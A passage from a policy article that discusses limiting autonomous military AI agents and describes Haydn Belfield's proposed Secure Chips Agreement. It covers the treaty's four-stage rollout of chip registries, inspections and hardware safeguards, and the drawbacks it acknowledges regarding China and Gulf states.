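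An agreement like this could still be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues think human approval matters most for severe or escalatory attacks. Requiring it could prevent a "flash war", in which a small AI mistake leads to reprisals before anyone can intervene. Selling only limited chips would not reduce that danger on the seller's side, because the seller's own agents would remain unrestricted.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

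Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would combine access to chips with rules for both buyers and sellers. An international agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, and only countries that met them could import large numbers of the best chips. A country that failed to meet them could try again after changing its practices.

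Belfield would introduce the system in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for passing the chip on properly, and inspectors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features, which could include location checks, limits on links between chips and remote shut-offs.
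4. Members stop selling large quantities of the best chips to countries outside the system.

Countries that could not buy normal chips might still receive ones with limited links. This part is closest to ank's proposal, but link limits hinder large training runs rather than agents, so a non-member's army would lose little. Still, the exporter could offer the chips with less fear of helping a rival train the next generation of models.

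Under Belfield's treaty, a government could get unrestricted chips by regulating its own AI developers and admitting inspectors, whereas ank's plan would limit a country's chips simply because it was foreign. A state that can escape the limit by changing its behaviour has a reason to cooperate and is less likely to conclude that the seller wants to keep it weak forever.

Belfield acknowledges several problems. The agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and ways to build good models with fewer chips. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent being put in a lower class. China might see the arrangement as hostile, though Belfield replied in 2024 that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would give it a way to regain access. That reply is weaker now that the United States licenses some H200 sales without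 such an agreement. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge numbers of chips, and Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to train them on small, scattered clusters.

He thinks the international agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The agreement would then be mutual among its members but one-sided toward China. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out the main terms of the nuclear treaty together. Neither superpower had to give up its weapons while the other kept them, but applying limits on agents only to China would mean asking it to accept roughly that.
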